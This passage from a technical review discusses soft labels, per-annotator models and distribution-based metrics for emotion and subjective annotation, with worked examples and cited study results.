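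Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, applied this to three research assistants' labels for *The Old Man and the Sea*. For the line "That's very kind of you," one assistant ticked sadness, surprise and trust, and the other two ticked joy and trust. The soft label is 1 for trust, 0.67 for joy, 0.33 each for sadness and surprise, and 0 for the other four emotions.

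The assistants had also rated the strength of each emotion they ticked from 0 to 10. Öhman and Koufakou rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 1 and used them as weights in a second kind of soft label. In its simplest form, this is an average:

q_k = (sum of the rescaled ratings for emotion k) / n

Anyone who did not tick the emotion counts as 0. The weighting separates mild joy from strong joy, but it mixes strength with the number of people who noticed the emotion. Joy gets 0.3 both when one assistant rates it 9 and the other two don't tick it, and when all three agree on a rating of 3.

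### Whose shares are they?

Like the majority label, the shares for the invented sentence depend on whom the recruiter hired. In country A, six of the seven people chose amusement (0.86) and one chose anger (0.14). In country B, all three chose anger. Country A supplied 70% of the annotators, so its shares have a weight of 0.7:

amusement = 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.6

anger = 0.7 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.4

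Giving the two countries equal weight changes the result:

amusement = 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.43

anger = 0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.57

Anger now leads, although nobody has changed their answer. Amusement leads only if country A's weight is above 7/12, or about 58%. A soft label therefore describes the particular mix of annotators recruited. Here it describes neither country well. A chatbot that uses 60% as its estimate of how many people find the sentence amusing will be too cautious in country A and badly wrong in country B.

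A problem with equal weights is that each person from country B has more than twice the influence of a person from country A. If one of the three people from country B had chosen amusement, it would lead again with about 0.6. Reweighting also requires annotators from each group. The GoEmotions annotators were all from India, so no weights could turn their shares into those of US readers.

Shares from a small pool of annotators are unreliable. Three annotators who each pick one emotion can only produce shares of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. If 70% of people in country B would choose anger, three people picked at random there would all choose it about a third of the time.

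In *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016) took 10,000 photographs of faces, each labelled by ten people, and checked how often a smaller number of labels gave the same emotion as the majority of all ten. Three labels did so for 46% of the photographs, five for about 67%, and seven for more than 80%. Since the leading emotion is this unstable when only a few people label each photograph, the exact shares must be unstable too.

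One partial remedy is smoothing, which adds a small constant to every emotion's count. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), a dissertation, uses a constant of 0.75 with four emotions. Three unanimous votes for anger then give it a share of (3 + 0.75)/(3 + 4 × 0.75), or 0.625, and each of the other emotions gets 0.125. The model is therefore not trained to predict anger with certainty on the basis of three votes. But the remaining share is split equally among the other emotions, even those no annotator would have chosen.

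### What the shares leave out

Soft labels discard the number of votes. One vote each for anger and sadness gives the same shares as 50 votes each, though the second result is much better evidence of an even split. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors*, tried to keep this information by having the model predict a range of plausible distributions instead of one. A narrower range indicates a more certain prediction of the split.

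Wu and colleagues also describe one case in which three annotators each choose a different emotion, and another in which every annotator chooses all three. If the shares have to add up to 1, each emotion gets a third in both cases. Separate shares distinguish the two cases, because each emotion then gets 1 in the second. But even separate shares don't show whether one person found two emotions together or different people found one each, as in the earlier example of fear and anticipation, so a model trained only on the shares can't learn the difference.

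Soft labels also don't record who gave which answer. Suppose that three out of ten annotators choose anger for each of 20 sentences. They could be the same three people every time, perhaps all from country B, or a different three for each sentence, and the soft labels would be the same in both cases. The first pattern suggests that a group reads these sentences differently, while the second suggests that the sentences are ambiguous. Being unable to distinguish them is a serious loss for anyone studying culture.

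The shares depend on whether annotators who left a unit blank count in n. Annotator 2 in the Hemingway study left most units blank, and counting these as "no" would have lowered the shares almost everywhere. Öhman and Koufakou therefore divide by the number of annotators who gave the unit at least one emotion. As written, this rule also seems to exclude anyone who deliberately chose "no emotion". If one annotator ticked fear and the other two chose "no emotion", fear would get a share of 1 instead of 0.33.

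A soft label over the eight listed emotions also loses any answer outside the list. For one unit, annotator 1 chose anticipation and fear, while annotator 3 ticked none of the eight and wrote "pessimism" in the box for other emotions. The soft label records nothing from annotator 3. Öhman and Koufakou suggest that pessimism may be an overlap of anticipation and fear, so the two annotators probably understood the passage in much the same way.

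### Do soft labels make better models?

Öhman and Koufakou trained BERT, a fairly small language model that researchers often adapt for classification, on hard labels, vote shares and intensity-weighted shares. Their hard label marks an emotion as present if any annotator ticked it, not only if a majority did. They scored the results with macro-F1, where higher is better, and SoftBCE, where lower is better. Macro-F1 converts the model's probabilities into yes-or-no answers and compares these with a yes-or-no standard. SoftBCE is the binary cross-entropy between the probabilities and the annotators' shares.

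| Training target | Macro-F1, all annotators | SoftBCE, all annotators | Macro-F1, without annotator 2 | SoftBCE, without annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.616 | 0.681 | 0.606 | 0.717 |
| Vote shares | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.588 | 0.564 |
| Intensity-weighted shares | 0.607 | 0.548 | 0.591 | 0.578 |

Hard labels did best on F1, and both kinds of soft label did clearly better on SoftBCE. This is roughly as expected, since training on each kind of label produces the kind of output that scores well on the matching measure. The differences in F1 are small, and each figure comes from a single training run. Intensity weighting gave a better SoftBCE than plain shares with all three annotators but a worse one without annotator 2, so it is unclear whether the intensity ratings helped.

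A model that ignored the text and answered 0.5 for every emotion would get a SoftBCE score of 0.69, barely worse than the hard-label model. The annotators ticked a little over two of the eight emotions per unit, so the average vote share per emotion is a bit over a quarter. By a rough calculation, always answering with that average would score about 0.58, the same as the model trained on vote shares. Soft labels evidently made the model less overconfident, but the scores are much weaker evidence that it learned which sentences divide readers. With an average of only two contributing annotators per unit, the data contained little information about that.

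Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in speech. They used IEMOCAP, a set of 10,039 utterances from acted conversations, with three annotators per utterance. All three agreed on only 24% of the utterances, and 25% had no single most common label. Developers normally discard that 25%, but soft labels let them use it. On the utterances that did have a single most common label, the hard-label model was 77.7% accurate and the soft-label model 72.3%. But across all the utterances, the soft-label model's probabilities were closer to the distribution of the annotators' labels, with a KL divergence of 0.54 against 0.76. Combining soft labels with the method that predicts a range of distributions recovered much of the lost accuracy (75.8%) and kept most of the improvement in divergence (0.56).

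Soft labels look better in *Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025), which compared them with majority labels and with an ensemble that predicts each annotator's answer and then takes a vote. The study tested two language models on four datasets, covering hate speech, abusive language, irony and the stance of documents on controversial topics. Soft labels had the highest macro-F1 in seven of the eight comparisons, even though predictions were scored against the majority label. The exception was one of the models on abusive language, where annotators disagreed least.

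However, the largest gains seem to come from weak baselines. On the hate-speech data, BERT had a macro-F1 of 47.8 (out of 100) with majority labels and 71.0 with soft labels. But a model that never predicts "hateful" would also score about 47.8, because 91% of the posts are not hateful according to the majority. The model trained on majority labels apparently did this. Soft labels prevented it, but standard remedies for rare categories might have done so too. Soft labels had the highest accuracy in only three of the eight comparisons.

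Muscato and colleagues also report that soft labels brought the output closer to the human distribution in all eight comparisons. They measured this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Some of the figures are puzzling, such as the majority-label BERT model's divergence of 0.694 on hate speech, which is very large for a model that agrees with the majority on 91% of posts. The soft labels also differ from the shares described above because they come from a softmax, a formula that would exaggerate differences between vote counts, turning six votes against four into 0.88 and 0.12. The paper is not clear about which numbers went into the softmax.

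Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, testing 14 training methods on six datasets and running each experiment three times. The datasets cover hate speech, offensiveness, misogyny, moral sentiment, areas of law and whether one sentence follows from another. They used two models of about 100 million parameters and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3. Soft labels beat majority labels in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and score. So did repeated labelling, which copies an item once for each judgment. More elaborate methods rarely did better than these two.

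Of the ten cases in which soft labels did not win, eight used accuracy or an F1 score based on majority labels, which fits the results for emotion. A developer who only needs the most common answer may gain nothing from soft labels, especially with a large model. With LLaMA 3, for example, soft labels did not beat majority labels on either score for offensiveness.

Soft labels and repeated labelling have the same average loss, but repeated labelling gave better results with LLaMA 3 on two of the datasets. Training longer with soft labels did not remove this difference. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that large models benefit from the flexibility of training on one answer at a time, although they did not test this. The drawback of repeated labelling is that a dataset with 100 annotations per item becomes 100 times as large.

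In these experiments, soft labels usually bring a model's output closer to the share of annotators who gave each answer, but their effect on predicting a single answer varies. All of these scores compare the model with the pooled answers of all annotators. A model could therefore score better and still be wrong about a small group, as the chatbot in the invented example would be about country B.

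### How new are soft labels for emotion?

Soft labels for emotion predate Öhman and Koufakou's work. They write that, to the best of their knowledge, researchers had not yet explored soft labels specifically for emotion annotation, which is wrong as a general claim. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* credits Steidl and colleagues with first proposing soft labels based on votes for emotion in speech, and Wu and colleagues used them in 2022. Barsoum and colleagues cite work from 2005 that let annotators record mixtures of emotions in speech, and a 2015 method for predicting a distribution of emotions from a face.

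For Barsoum and colleagues' dataset, FER+, ten people labelled each of the roughly 35,000 training photographs with one of eight emotions. The researchers trained a network on the share of people who chose each emotion, using the cross-entropy loss described above. They reset an emotion's count to zero if it had been tagged "less than once", which presumably means once or less, so they would have removed any label that only one person chose. Over five runs, the average accuracy was 84.7% with soft labels and 83.9% with majority labels. A method that drew one of the ten answers at random in each round of training reached 85.0%.

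Barsoum and colleagues, however, used soft labels to predict the majority label more accurately. They described crowdworkers' labels as noisy, scored every method against the majority label, and did not test whether the model reproduced the disagreement.

*Emotion Distribution Learning from Texts* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) had already treated emotion in text as a distribution, because one sentence often contains several emotions of different strengths. This differs from annotator disagreement, since a single reader can find both joy and sadness in a sentence. The two can look the same in the training data, so a dataset's makers need to say which one their numbers represent.

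Öhman and Koufakou's study may be the first to combine a separate vote share for each emotion in a text, explicit treatment of missing answers, and a score based on the shares. Earlier researchers had also gone beyond averages. According to Wu and colleagues, Fayek and colleagues trained a separate speech model on each annotator's labels and found that the models together performed about as well as one trained on soft labels. That comparison used accuracy, which would not show whether each model had captured how its annotator differed from the others.

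## How can a model learn to predict one annotator's answer?

A per-annotator model takes a text and a person as input and predicts the label that person would give. For the three people from country B, the right output for "You finally made it on time" is anger, even though six of the ten annotators chose amusement. Existing designs represent the person in one of four ways: as a layer of the network, as a vector (a list of numbers) learned during training, as a few statistics about the person's past ratings, or as text in a language model's prompt.

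### One output for each annotator

The most direct method is to train a separate model on each person's labels, but most people label too few texts for that. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, let the annotators share most of one network:

1. BERT turns text i into a vector of 768 numbers, h_i. All annotators share this part, the encoder.
2. Each annotator j has a separate final layer, with weights w_j and a constant b_j. For a yes-or-no question, it gives the probability that this annotator answers yes: p_ij = σ(w_j · h_i + b_j), where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
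3. The loss is the cross-entropy between p_ij and the annotator's actual answer, summed over the answers that exist. Blanks add nothing to it.

Each label therefore adjusts both the annotator's own layer and the shared encoder, so a person with few labels still benefits from everyone else's.

The main test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators marked as hate speech or not. The shared network predicted individual labels with an F1 of 63.2 (out of 100), compared with 60.9 for separate models, and took 22 minutes to train instead of 158. It also predicted the majority label slightly better than a model trained on majority labels (59.5 against 57.3). Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did not score that majority model on individual labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much the separate outputs improve on predicting the same answer for every annotator.

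The results for emotion were weaker. On GoEmotions, with its 82 annotators, the shared network predicted the majority label better than the baseline for joy and sadness but worse for anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Some annotators had never ticked a particular emotion in the training data, so their layers had no positive examples of it. After the researchers removed the 29 annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels, the network did better on four of the six emotions, though most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Removing annotators also excludes some of the individuals the method is meant to represent.

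The spread of the predicted answers can indicate how much people will disagree about a text. On the Gab posts, it matched the annotators' real disagreement better than two standard measures of a model's uncertainty. However, a model that predicted the amount of disagreement directly, without modeling individual annotators, did about equally well. A developer who only wants to know which posts to send to a human moderator may not need a prediction for each annotator.

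### A vector for each annotator

In the formula above, every annotator adds 769 numbers for training to set. In one dataset of offensive tweets, the average annotator had labelled only 60 texts. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, therefore gave all annotators the same final layer and represented each person by a vector, f_j, which the model adds to the vector for the text:

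g_ij = h_i + f_j

The final layer turns g_ij into a prediction. The loss has three parts:

loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ‖f_j‖ + α × contrastive loss

The middle term penalises long vectors, which makes the model less likely to infer strong personal tendencies from only a few labels. The contrastive loss moves two annotators' vectors closer together when they gave a text the same label and further apart when they disagreed. The constants λ and α weight these two terms.

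Mokhberian and colleagues compared this design with a model that has one output per annotator and a model that predicts the majority label for everyone. The table gives F1 scores calculated in two ways. The first counts every annotator equally, and the second counts every label equally, so people who labelled a lot dominate the score.

| Dataset and weighting | Same answer for everyone | One output per annotator | Annotator vectors |
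|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets, annotators equal | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| Offensive tweets, labels equal | 72.0 | 74.2 | 77.4 |
| Irony, annotators equal | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| Irony, labels equal | 60.2 | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| Tweets in a racial-bias study, annotators equal | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| Tweets in a racial-bias study, labels equal | 72.0 | 77.7 | 80.0 |

When annotators count equally, a model with one output per annotator does worse on all three datasets than one that predicts the same answer for everyone. It does better when labels count equally, so it seems to help mainly with annotators who labeled many items. The vectors help with both weightings, although on irony, when annotators count equally, their improvement over predicting the same answer for everyone is within the variation between runs.

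This way of adding the vector has a drawback that matters for cultural differences. If the shared final layer is a single linear layer with weights W and constant b, as the description suggests, its output before conversion to probabilities is

W(h_i + f_j) + b = W h_i + b + W f_j

The last term depends on the person but not on the text. For a yes-or-no question, the model therefore ranks all texts from least to most offensive in the same order for everyone, and only the threshold for calling a text offensive can differ between people. This can represent strict and lenient annotators, but not someone from country B who hears anger in teasing and agrees with country A about everything else. Separate final layers can represent that person because each layer has its own weights for the features of the text.

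Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, avoid this limit by adding the annotator's vector before BERT processes the sentence. They multiply the vector by a weight that depends on both the sentence and the annotator, so the same vector can matter a lot for one sentence and hardly at all for another. They train the model with ordinary cross-entropy on each annotator's label.

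They also tried a second kind of vector for each person. Each possible label has a vector, and the person's vector is the average of the vectors for all the labels they gave to other texts. This average depends only on how often the person uses each label, so it contains no information about which texts got which labels.

On a version of GoEmotions with four labels, BERT predicted individual answers with 63.0% accuracy from the text alone. Adding the vector of past labels raised this to 68.5%, and the freely learned vector raised it to 70.0%. Knowing people's habits in using the labels was therefore enough for most of the improvement, without any information about how they read particular comments. Adding the annotator's ID code to the text lowered accuracy to 60.9%.

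### How far a person departs from others

A person's habits can also go into the model as numbers that researchers calculate beforehand. Miłkowski, Gruza and colleagues (2021), in *Personal Bias in Prediction of Emotions Elicited by Textual Opinions*, had ratings of about 7,000 Polish reviews of hotels, medical services and other subjects. More than 8,800 people took part, with around 50 per review. They rated eight emotions and the level of arousal from 0 to 4, and how pleasant the feeling was from −3 to 3. For each emotion c, the researchers calculated a Personal Emotional Bias for person u:

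PEB(u, c) = average over the person's past texts of (v − μ) / σ

Here v is the person's rating of a text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of other people's ratings of it. Suppose someone rates the anger in three reviews 3, 2 and 1, while the means are 1, 1.5 and 1 and the standard deviations are 1, 0.5 and 1. The three results are 2, 1 and 0, so their average, the PEB for anger, is 1. On average, this person rates anger one standard deviation higher than others do.

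The network receives a vector for the text and the ten PEB values, and outputs ten ratings. To test it, Miłkowski and colleagues left a tenth of the people out of training and predicted those people's ratings of reviews that the network also had not seen. They measured the share of variation in ratings that each model explained (R²).

| What the model received | All ten ratings | Surprise | Pleasantness |
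|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 13% | 1% | 32% |
| PEB only | 32% | 43% | 9% |
| Text and PEB | 46% | 45% | 42% |

Adding age, education and other personal details improved the text-only model by only about one percentage point. Five to seven past ratings gave most of PEB's benefit, and even one helped, especially if it was for a review that people had disagreed about.

The gain is very large, but the 32% in the middle row comes from general differences between people, because a model with only the PEB values predicts the same ratings from a given person for every review. One person may rate surprise highly throughout, and another may hardly use the scale. These habits may reflect real differences in what people feel, or only in how they understand the numbers. Because PEB is an average, it also hides differences that depend on the text. Someone who finds more anger than most readers do in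 teasing, but less in complaints, may have a PEB of 0, like a typical reader.

Miłkowski and colleagues also machine-translated the reviews into eight languages and got almost the same scores in each. The ratings still came from the Polish respondents, so this tests whether the method works with text in those languages, not whether it can predict how a Spanish or Russian reader would feel.

*Human-centered neural reasoning for subjective content processing*, a 2023 follow-up by several of the same researchers, introduced five models that learn a person's bias during training. They outperformed models without personal information on all 14 tasks, which covered offensiveness, emotion and humour. The learned bias correlated strongly with the bias calculated with the formula, which suggests that much of what the models learn is again a general tendency.

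A related method comes from recommender systems, which predict how a customer would rate a film. The labels form a table with a row for each text and a column for each annotator, and most cells are blank. Matrix factorization gives every row a vector p_i and every column a vector q_j, predicts each rating as p_i · q_j, and adjusts the vectors to reduce the squared error on the filled cells. The dot product allows the predicted ratings to rank the same texts differently for different annotators. However, the basic method doesn't use the content of the texts, so it can't predict ratings for a text that nobody has labelled.

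### Showing a language model someone's past labels

The results so far date from 2021 to 2023, and most come from small encoders such as BERT. Since then, researchers have begun to put some of a person's labelled texts in a large language model's prompt and ask how that person would label a new one. This method, called in-context learning, can work without changing the model's parameters. For someone from country B, the prompt might contain ten remarks with that person's labels, followed by "You finally made it on time".

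Ignatev and colleagues used this method in a 2025 competition on learning from disagreement (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*). Their system predicts each annotator's labels separately and then combines the predictions into a soft label. If it predicted all ten people's answers in the invented example correctly, it would recover the shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and also show who gave each answer.

Sorensen and Choi's system, described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), adds two rounds of training. According to the competition's overview, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), they first trained a language model on more than 40 datasets in which answers vary, to make it better at using examples. The datasets ranged from coin flips to individual people's preferences between chatbot answers. They then trained the model further on each competition dataset, with examples from the annotators and their demographic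 details in the prompt. In this kind of training, the loss is normally the negative log-probability of the label the person gave.

Older designs are still in use. In the same competition, one team trained BERT on text-annotator pairs, and another used a shared network with several outputs. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group instead of each person. It reports better results than majority labels or individual models, with fewer resources needed for training. Grouping gives the model more labels to learn from, but it treats everyone in a group alike, so it depends on whether the groups capture the important differences between annotators.

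### What a new person has to supply

Most of these tests concern people whose labels were in the training data. A chatbot or moderation system may have a hundred annotators and millions of users, so almost none of its users will have labeled any of that data.

| Design | What a new person must supply | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| One output per annotator | Enough labels to train a layer | Add and train a new output |
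| Learned vector | Some labels | Train a new vector; the rest can stay fixed |
| Personal Emotional Bias | Ratings of a few texts that others have rated | Calculate the bias; no training |
| Matrix factorization | Ratings of texts already in the table | Fit a new column vector |
| Examples in a prompt | A few labelled texts | Put them in the prompt; no training is strictly necessary |

A network with one output for each of 82 annotators has no output for a new annotator. Its developers could average the 82 outputs, but that would give the pooled answer that per-annotator models were meant to improve on. They could also use a similar annotator's output, but to find one they would need labels from the new annotator or a guess based on personal details. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that an international platform could use such a network to follow local values without retraining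 a model for each culture. The platform would need enough existing annotators from each place and would have to know whose outputs to use for whom.

Learned vectors have the same problem. When Deng and colleagues tested BERT on annotators who were absent from training, its accuracy on GoEmotions was 62.9% from the text alone and 61.3 to 62.0% with vectors added, depending on which ones were used. On a sentiment dataset, the vectors lowered accuracy from 43.9% to between 37.0 and 40.8%. Deng and colleagues describe the loss as minimal on most datasets, which is fair, but the seven-point gain on GoEmotions for annotators seen in training disappeared.

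PEB and prompting are more practical because a user could label half a dozen texts when first opening an app. The Polish study is good evidence that this works for general tendencies. Six hotel reviews would probably not reveal a reading that appears only in certain situations, such as anger at a remark about punctuality. The examples would have to include something similar.

### Who do these models predict well?

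A model's average score can hide large differences in how well it predicts each annotator. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make larger errors for annotators who often disagree with others, and for those who give few labels. They used 46 English datasets from 16 sources, all with yes-or-no answers or numerical ratings. The datasets covered hate speech, politeness, sentiment and emotion, but did not include GoEmotions, whose labels have no natural order.

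The 15 algorithms included shared networks with one output per annotator, recommender methods, and a recent general model for filling in tables. Three simply predicted an average, such as the average rating of the text. Large language models were left out because in preliminary experiments they cost too much and performed no better.

An annotator's disagreement score on a text is the share of the text's other annotators who gave a different answer. In the invented example, six of the nine others disagree with each person from country B, so each of those people scores 0.67. Four of the nine others disagree with each person who chose amusement, so each of those people scores 0.44. An annotator's score for a whole dataset is the average of their scores on the texts they labeled. Their sparsity is the share of texts they did not label.

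Lowmanstone and colleagues trained each algorithm once on about 95% of the labels in each dataset and measured its error on the remaining 5%. They then fitted this regression:

error = α + β_D × disagreement + β_S × sparsity + γ × test labels + ε

The error is the mean squared error for one annotator, divided by the square of the rating range so that different scales are comparable. Each combination of algorithm and dataset has its own constant α, so the regression compares annotators only within the same dataset. Disagreement and sparsity are measured in standard deviations from the dataset's average. The next term adjusts for the number of test labels an annotator had, on a logarithmic scale, and ε is the part of the error that the regression doesn't explain. Annotators with more test labels get more weight in the fit because their error estimates are more reliable.

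| Term | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (β_D) | 0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 | 0.00000004 |
| Sparsity (β_S) | 0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 | 0.158 |

For an annotator whose disagreement is one standard deviation above average, the model's mean squared error is higher by 2.5% of the squared range. That is an increase of 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 2.5 more mistakes per 100 labels if the model answers yes or no. The increase is modest for one standard deviation but larger for people far from the average. The effect remained when the researchers resampled the dataset families 10,000 times and when they left out each family of algorithms in turn.

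The sparsity result is more surprising, since Mokhberian and colleagues had found that one output per annotator worked badly for people with few labels in a dataset of offensive tweets. The narrow confidence interval rules out a large linear effect, but in the Polish study most of the benefit of extra labels came from the first few. In a dataset of 10,000 texts, going from 5 labels to 50 changes sparsity only from 0.9995 to 0.995. With 5% of labels in the test set, someone who gave 20 labels will have about one there and so count for little. Everyone also had at least one training label. The result is therefore better evidence that going from 500 labels to 2,000 adds little than that two labels are enough.

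The result for disagreement is a problem for methods meant to preserve minority readings. If a developer uses such a model to predict missing answers from country B's annotators, the errors will probably be largest where those annotators differ from country A's. This is to some extent unavoidable, because models learn about each person partly from other people's labels, which are less informative about someone unusual. An annotator who agrees with everyone else from country B still gets a high disagreement score if most annotators come from country A. Adding annotators from country B would give the model more people to learn from, and may help more than collecting more labels from the same three.

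Lowmanstone and colleagues also suggest that dataset makers who want models to perform well should write guidelines that increase agreement. This might improve the scores, but prescriptive guidelines would do so by removing the readings that the model was supposed to learn.

### Unusual or just inconsistent?

Error may be high for annotators who disagree with others simply because some of them are careless or change their minds from one day to the next. No model can predict random answers well.

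An annotator who often disagrees with the others isn't necessarily hard to predict. Suppose that everyone else agrees about a set of yes-or-no questions. A person who answers by flipping a coin disagrees with them half the time, and no model can be expected to predict this person's answers correctly more than half the time. A person who always gives the opposite answer disagrees every time but is perfectly predictable. Mokhberian and colleagues added artificial annotators of this second kind to their data, and the learned vectors clearly separated them from artificial annotators who always sided with the majority.

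We can't tell from Lowmanstone and colleagues' study how many of the people with high scores resemble the coin-flipper. Their regression doesn't include a measure of how consistent each person's answers are, and they relied on the makers of the original datasets to remove invalid answers. Abercrombie and colleagues' retest of annotators suggests that inconsistency could account for a good part of the error. But it would explain the link with disagreement only if dissenters are less consistent than other people, which nobody has shown for these datasets.

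Some evidence suggests that part of the disagreement is systematic. Mokhberian and colleagues compared accuracy for the quarter of annotators least similar to the majority with accuracy for everyone else. On offensive tweets, the gap was 0.14 when the model predicted the same answer for everyone and 0.07 when it used annotator vectors. On the tweets from the racial-bias study, the gap fell from 0.20 to 0.05. These improvements would be hard to explain if the dissenters were answering at random. On irony, the gap fell only from 0.14 to 0.12, so those dissenters may have been less consistent, or the model may have been unable to learn what they had in common.

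Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking annotators to label some texts twice, then comparing the model's error for each person with how inconsistent that person's labels are. Without repeated labels, they could still check whether extra training labels reduce the error for dissenters. More examples should help a model learn a consistent minority reading but would do little to help it predict someone who answers at random. Lowmanstone and colleagues estimated the effects of disagreement and sparsity separately, but did not test whether the effect of one depends on the other.

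## How should a model of disagreement be scored?

Researchers usually score a classifier by accuracy, the share of items on which its most probable label matches the majority label. For "You finally made it on time", which 60% of annotators labeled as amusement, a model that gives amusement a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.99 both count as correct. A model that gives it 0.49 counts as wrong, although 0.49 is much closer to the annotators' 0.6 than 0.99 is.

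Accuracy can miss large improvements in how well a model predicts disagreement. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used 3,113 pairs of statements, with 100 annotators judging whether the second statement followed from the first. Training on soft labels instead of majority labels raised accuracy only from 76.9% to 77.8%, which could be chance, but it cut the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the distribution of annotators' labels from 0.226 to 0.136.

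Expected calibration error, a common check on overconfidence, has the same problem. It compares a model's confidence in its top answer with how often that answer matches the majority label. If 62% of annotators choose an answer and the model gives it a probability of 0.62, the model counts as underconfident, because that answer is always the majority label. In Kohli's experiment, the majority-label model had the lower calibration error (0.036 against 0.098). *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) rejects the measure for tasks like these because the measure ignores every probability except the highest.

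### Comparing two sets of shares

The alternative is to compare the model's probabilities, p_k, with the annotators' shares, q_k. Cross-entropy, −Σ q_k log p_k, can serve as a score as well as a training loss. Its lowest possible value depends on how much the annotators disagree, so a perfect prediction scores 0.67 on the invented sentence but 0 on a sentence with a unanimous label. It also grows without limit as the model's probability for a label that some annotator chose approaches zero.

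Manhattan distance adds up the differences:

Manhattan distance = Σ |p_k − q_k|

If each annotator picks one answer, it runs from 0 to 2. Some papers report half of it, under the name total variation distance.

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares both sets of shares with their midpoint, m_k = (p_k + q_k)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ p_k log(p_k / m_k) + ½ Σ q_k log(q_k / m_k)

Jensen-Shannon divergence gives the same result if you swap the model's and the annotators' label distributions, and it never exceeds log 2, which is 0.69 with natural logarithms and 1 with base 2.

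Suppose a model gives the invented sentence 0.9 for amusement and 0.1 for anger. The Manhattan distance is |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6. For the JSD, the midpoint is 0.75 and 0.25. The first sum is 0.9 log(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.25) = 0.072, and the second is 0.6 log(0.6/0.75) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.25) = 0.054. The JSD is their average, 0.063.

| Amusement / anger | Majority label | Cross-entropy | Manhattan | JSD |
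|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.40 | right | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 / 0.10 | right | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 0.30 / 0.70 | wrong | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | right | 1.85 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

The models that predict 0.90 and 0.30 are off by the same amount in opposite directions, so their Manhattan distances are equal. The model that predicts 0.90 does worse on the other two measures because it gives a probability of only 0.10 to an answer that four people chose.

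None of these measures takes account of order, which matters for ratings. If every annotator rates the anger in a text as 1 on a scale from 0 to 3, a model that predicts 2 for everyone is less wrong than one that predicts 3, but both have a Manhattan distance of 2. Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, multiplies each share that is in the wrong place by how far it has to move. On a scale with steps of 1, this comes to

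Wasserstein distance = Σ |P_k − Q_k|

where P_k and Q_k are the predicted and actual shares of ratings at or below k. The two models score 1 and 2. The maximum is the length of the scale, so a score on a six-point scale is not comparable with one on an eleven-point scale.

When annotators can tick several answers, researchers can calculate a distance for each answer and average the distances. For emotion, this average can be misleading. If nobody ticks 24 of 27 emotions for a comment, a model that gives those 24 a probability near zero will have a low average distance, whatever it predicts for the other three.

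### Scoring predictions about individuals

A per-annotator model predicts t_j, the answer of annotator j. With yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0, and predictions written as p_j, the error for an item with a annotators is

per-annotator error = (1/a) Σ |t_j − p_j|

This is simply the share of answers that the model got wrong. For ratings, researchers divide each difference by the range of the scale.

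A model can correctly predict the share of annotators who chose each label and still be wrong about most individual annotators. Suppose six of ten annotators chose amusement and four chose anger. If the model predicts anger for four of the six who chose amusement, and amusement for all four who chose anger, it still predicts six votes to four. The Manhattan distance between the predicted and actual shares is therefore 0, but eight of the ten individual predictions are wrong.

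### Does the model know which items divide people?

A model can also get closer to the annotators' shares just by being less confident on every item. Kohli tested this with label smoothing, which mixes the majority label with equal weight on all answers. At one setting, every training item had a target of 0.8 for the majority answer and 0.1 for each of the other two, however much the annotators had disagreed. Label smoothing requires no extra labels, yet it lowered the KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.177, which is more than half of the improvement from real soft labels.

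To test whether a model had learned which items were contested, Kohli correlated the entropy of its probabilities for each item with the entropy of the annotators' answers. The correlation was 0.49 for majority labels, between 0.45 and 0.49 for five strengths of smoothing, and 0.64 for soft labels. The strongest smoothing had a lower KL divergence than soft labels on the most contested third of the items (0.143 against 0.167), but one more than twice as high on the clearest third (0.265 against 0.121).

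Soft labels do not always avoid this trade-off. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments but made them worse on unanimous ones. The models were also poor at ranking contested comments above unanimous ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they beat a simple word-frequency baseline by only 0.01 to 0.08. An overall distance would not show any of this, so it makes sense to report contested and unanimous items separately.

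### The 2023 competition

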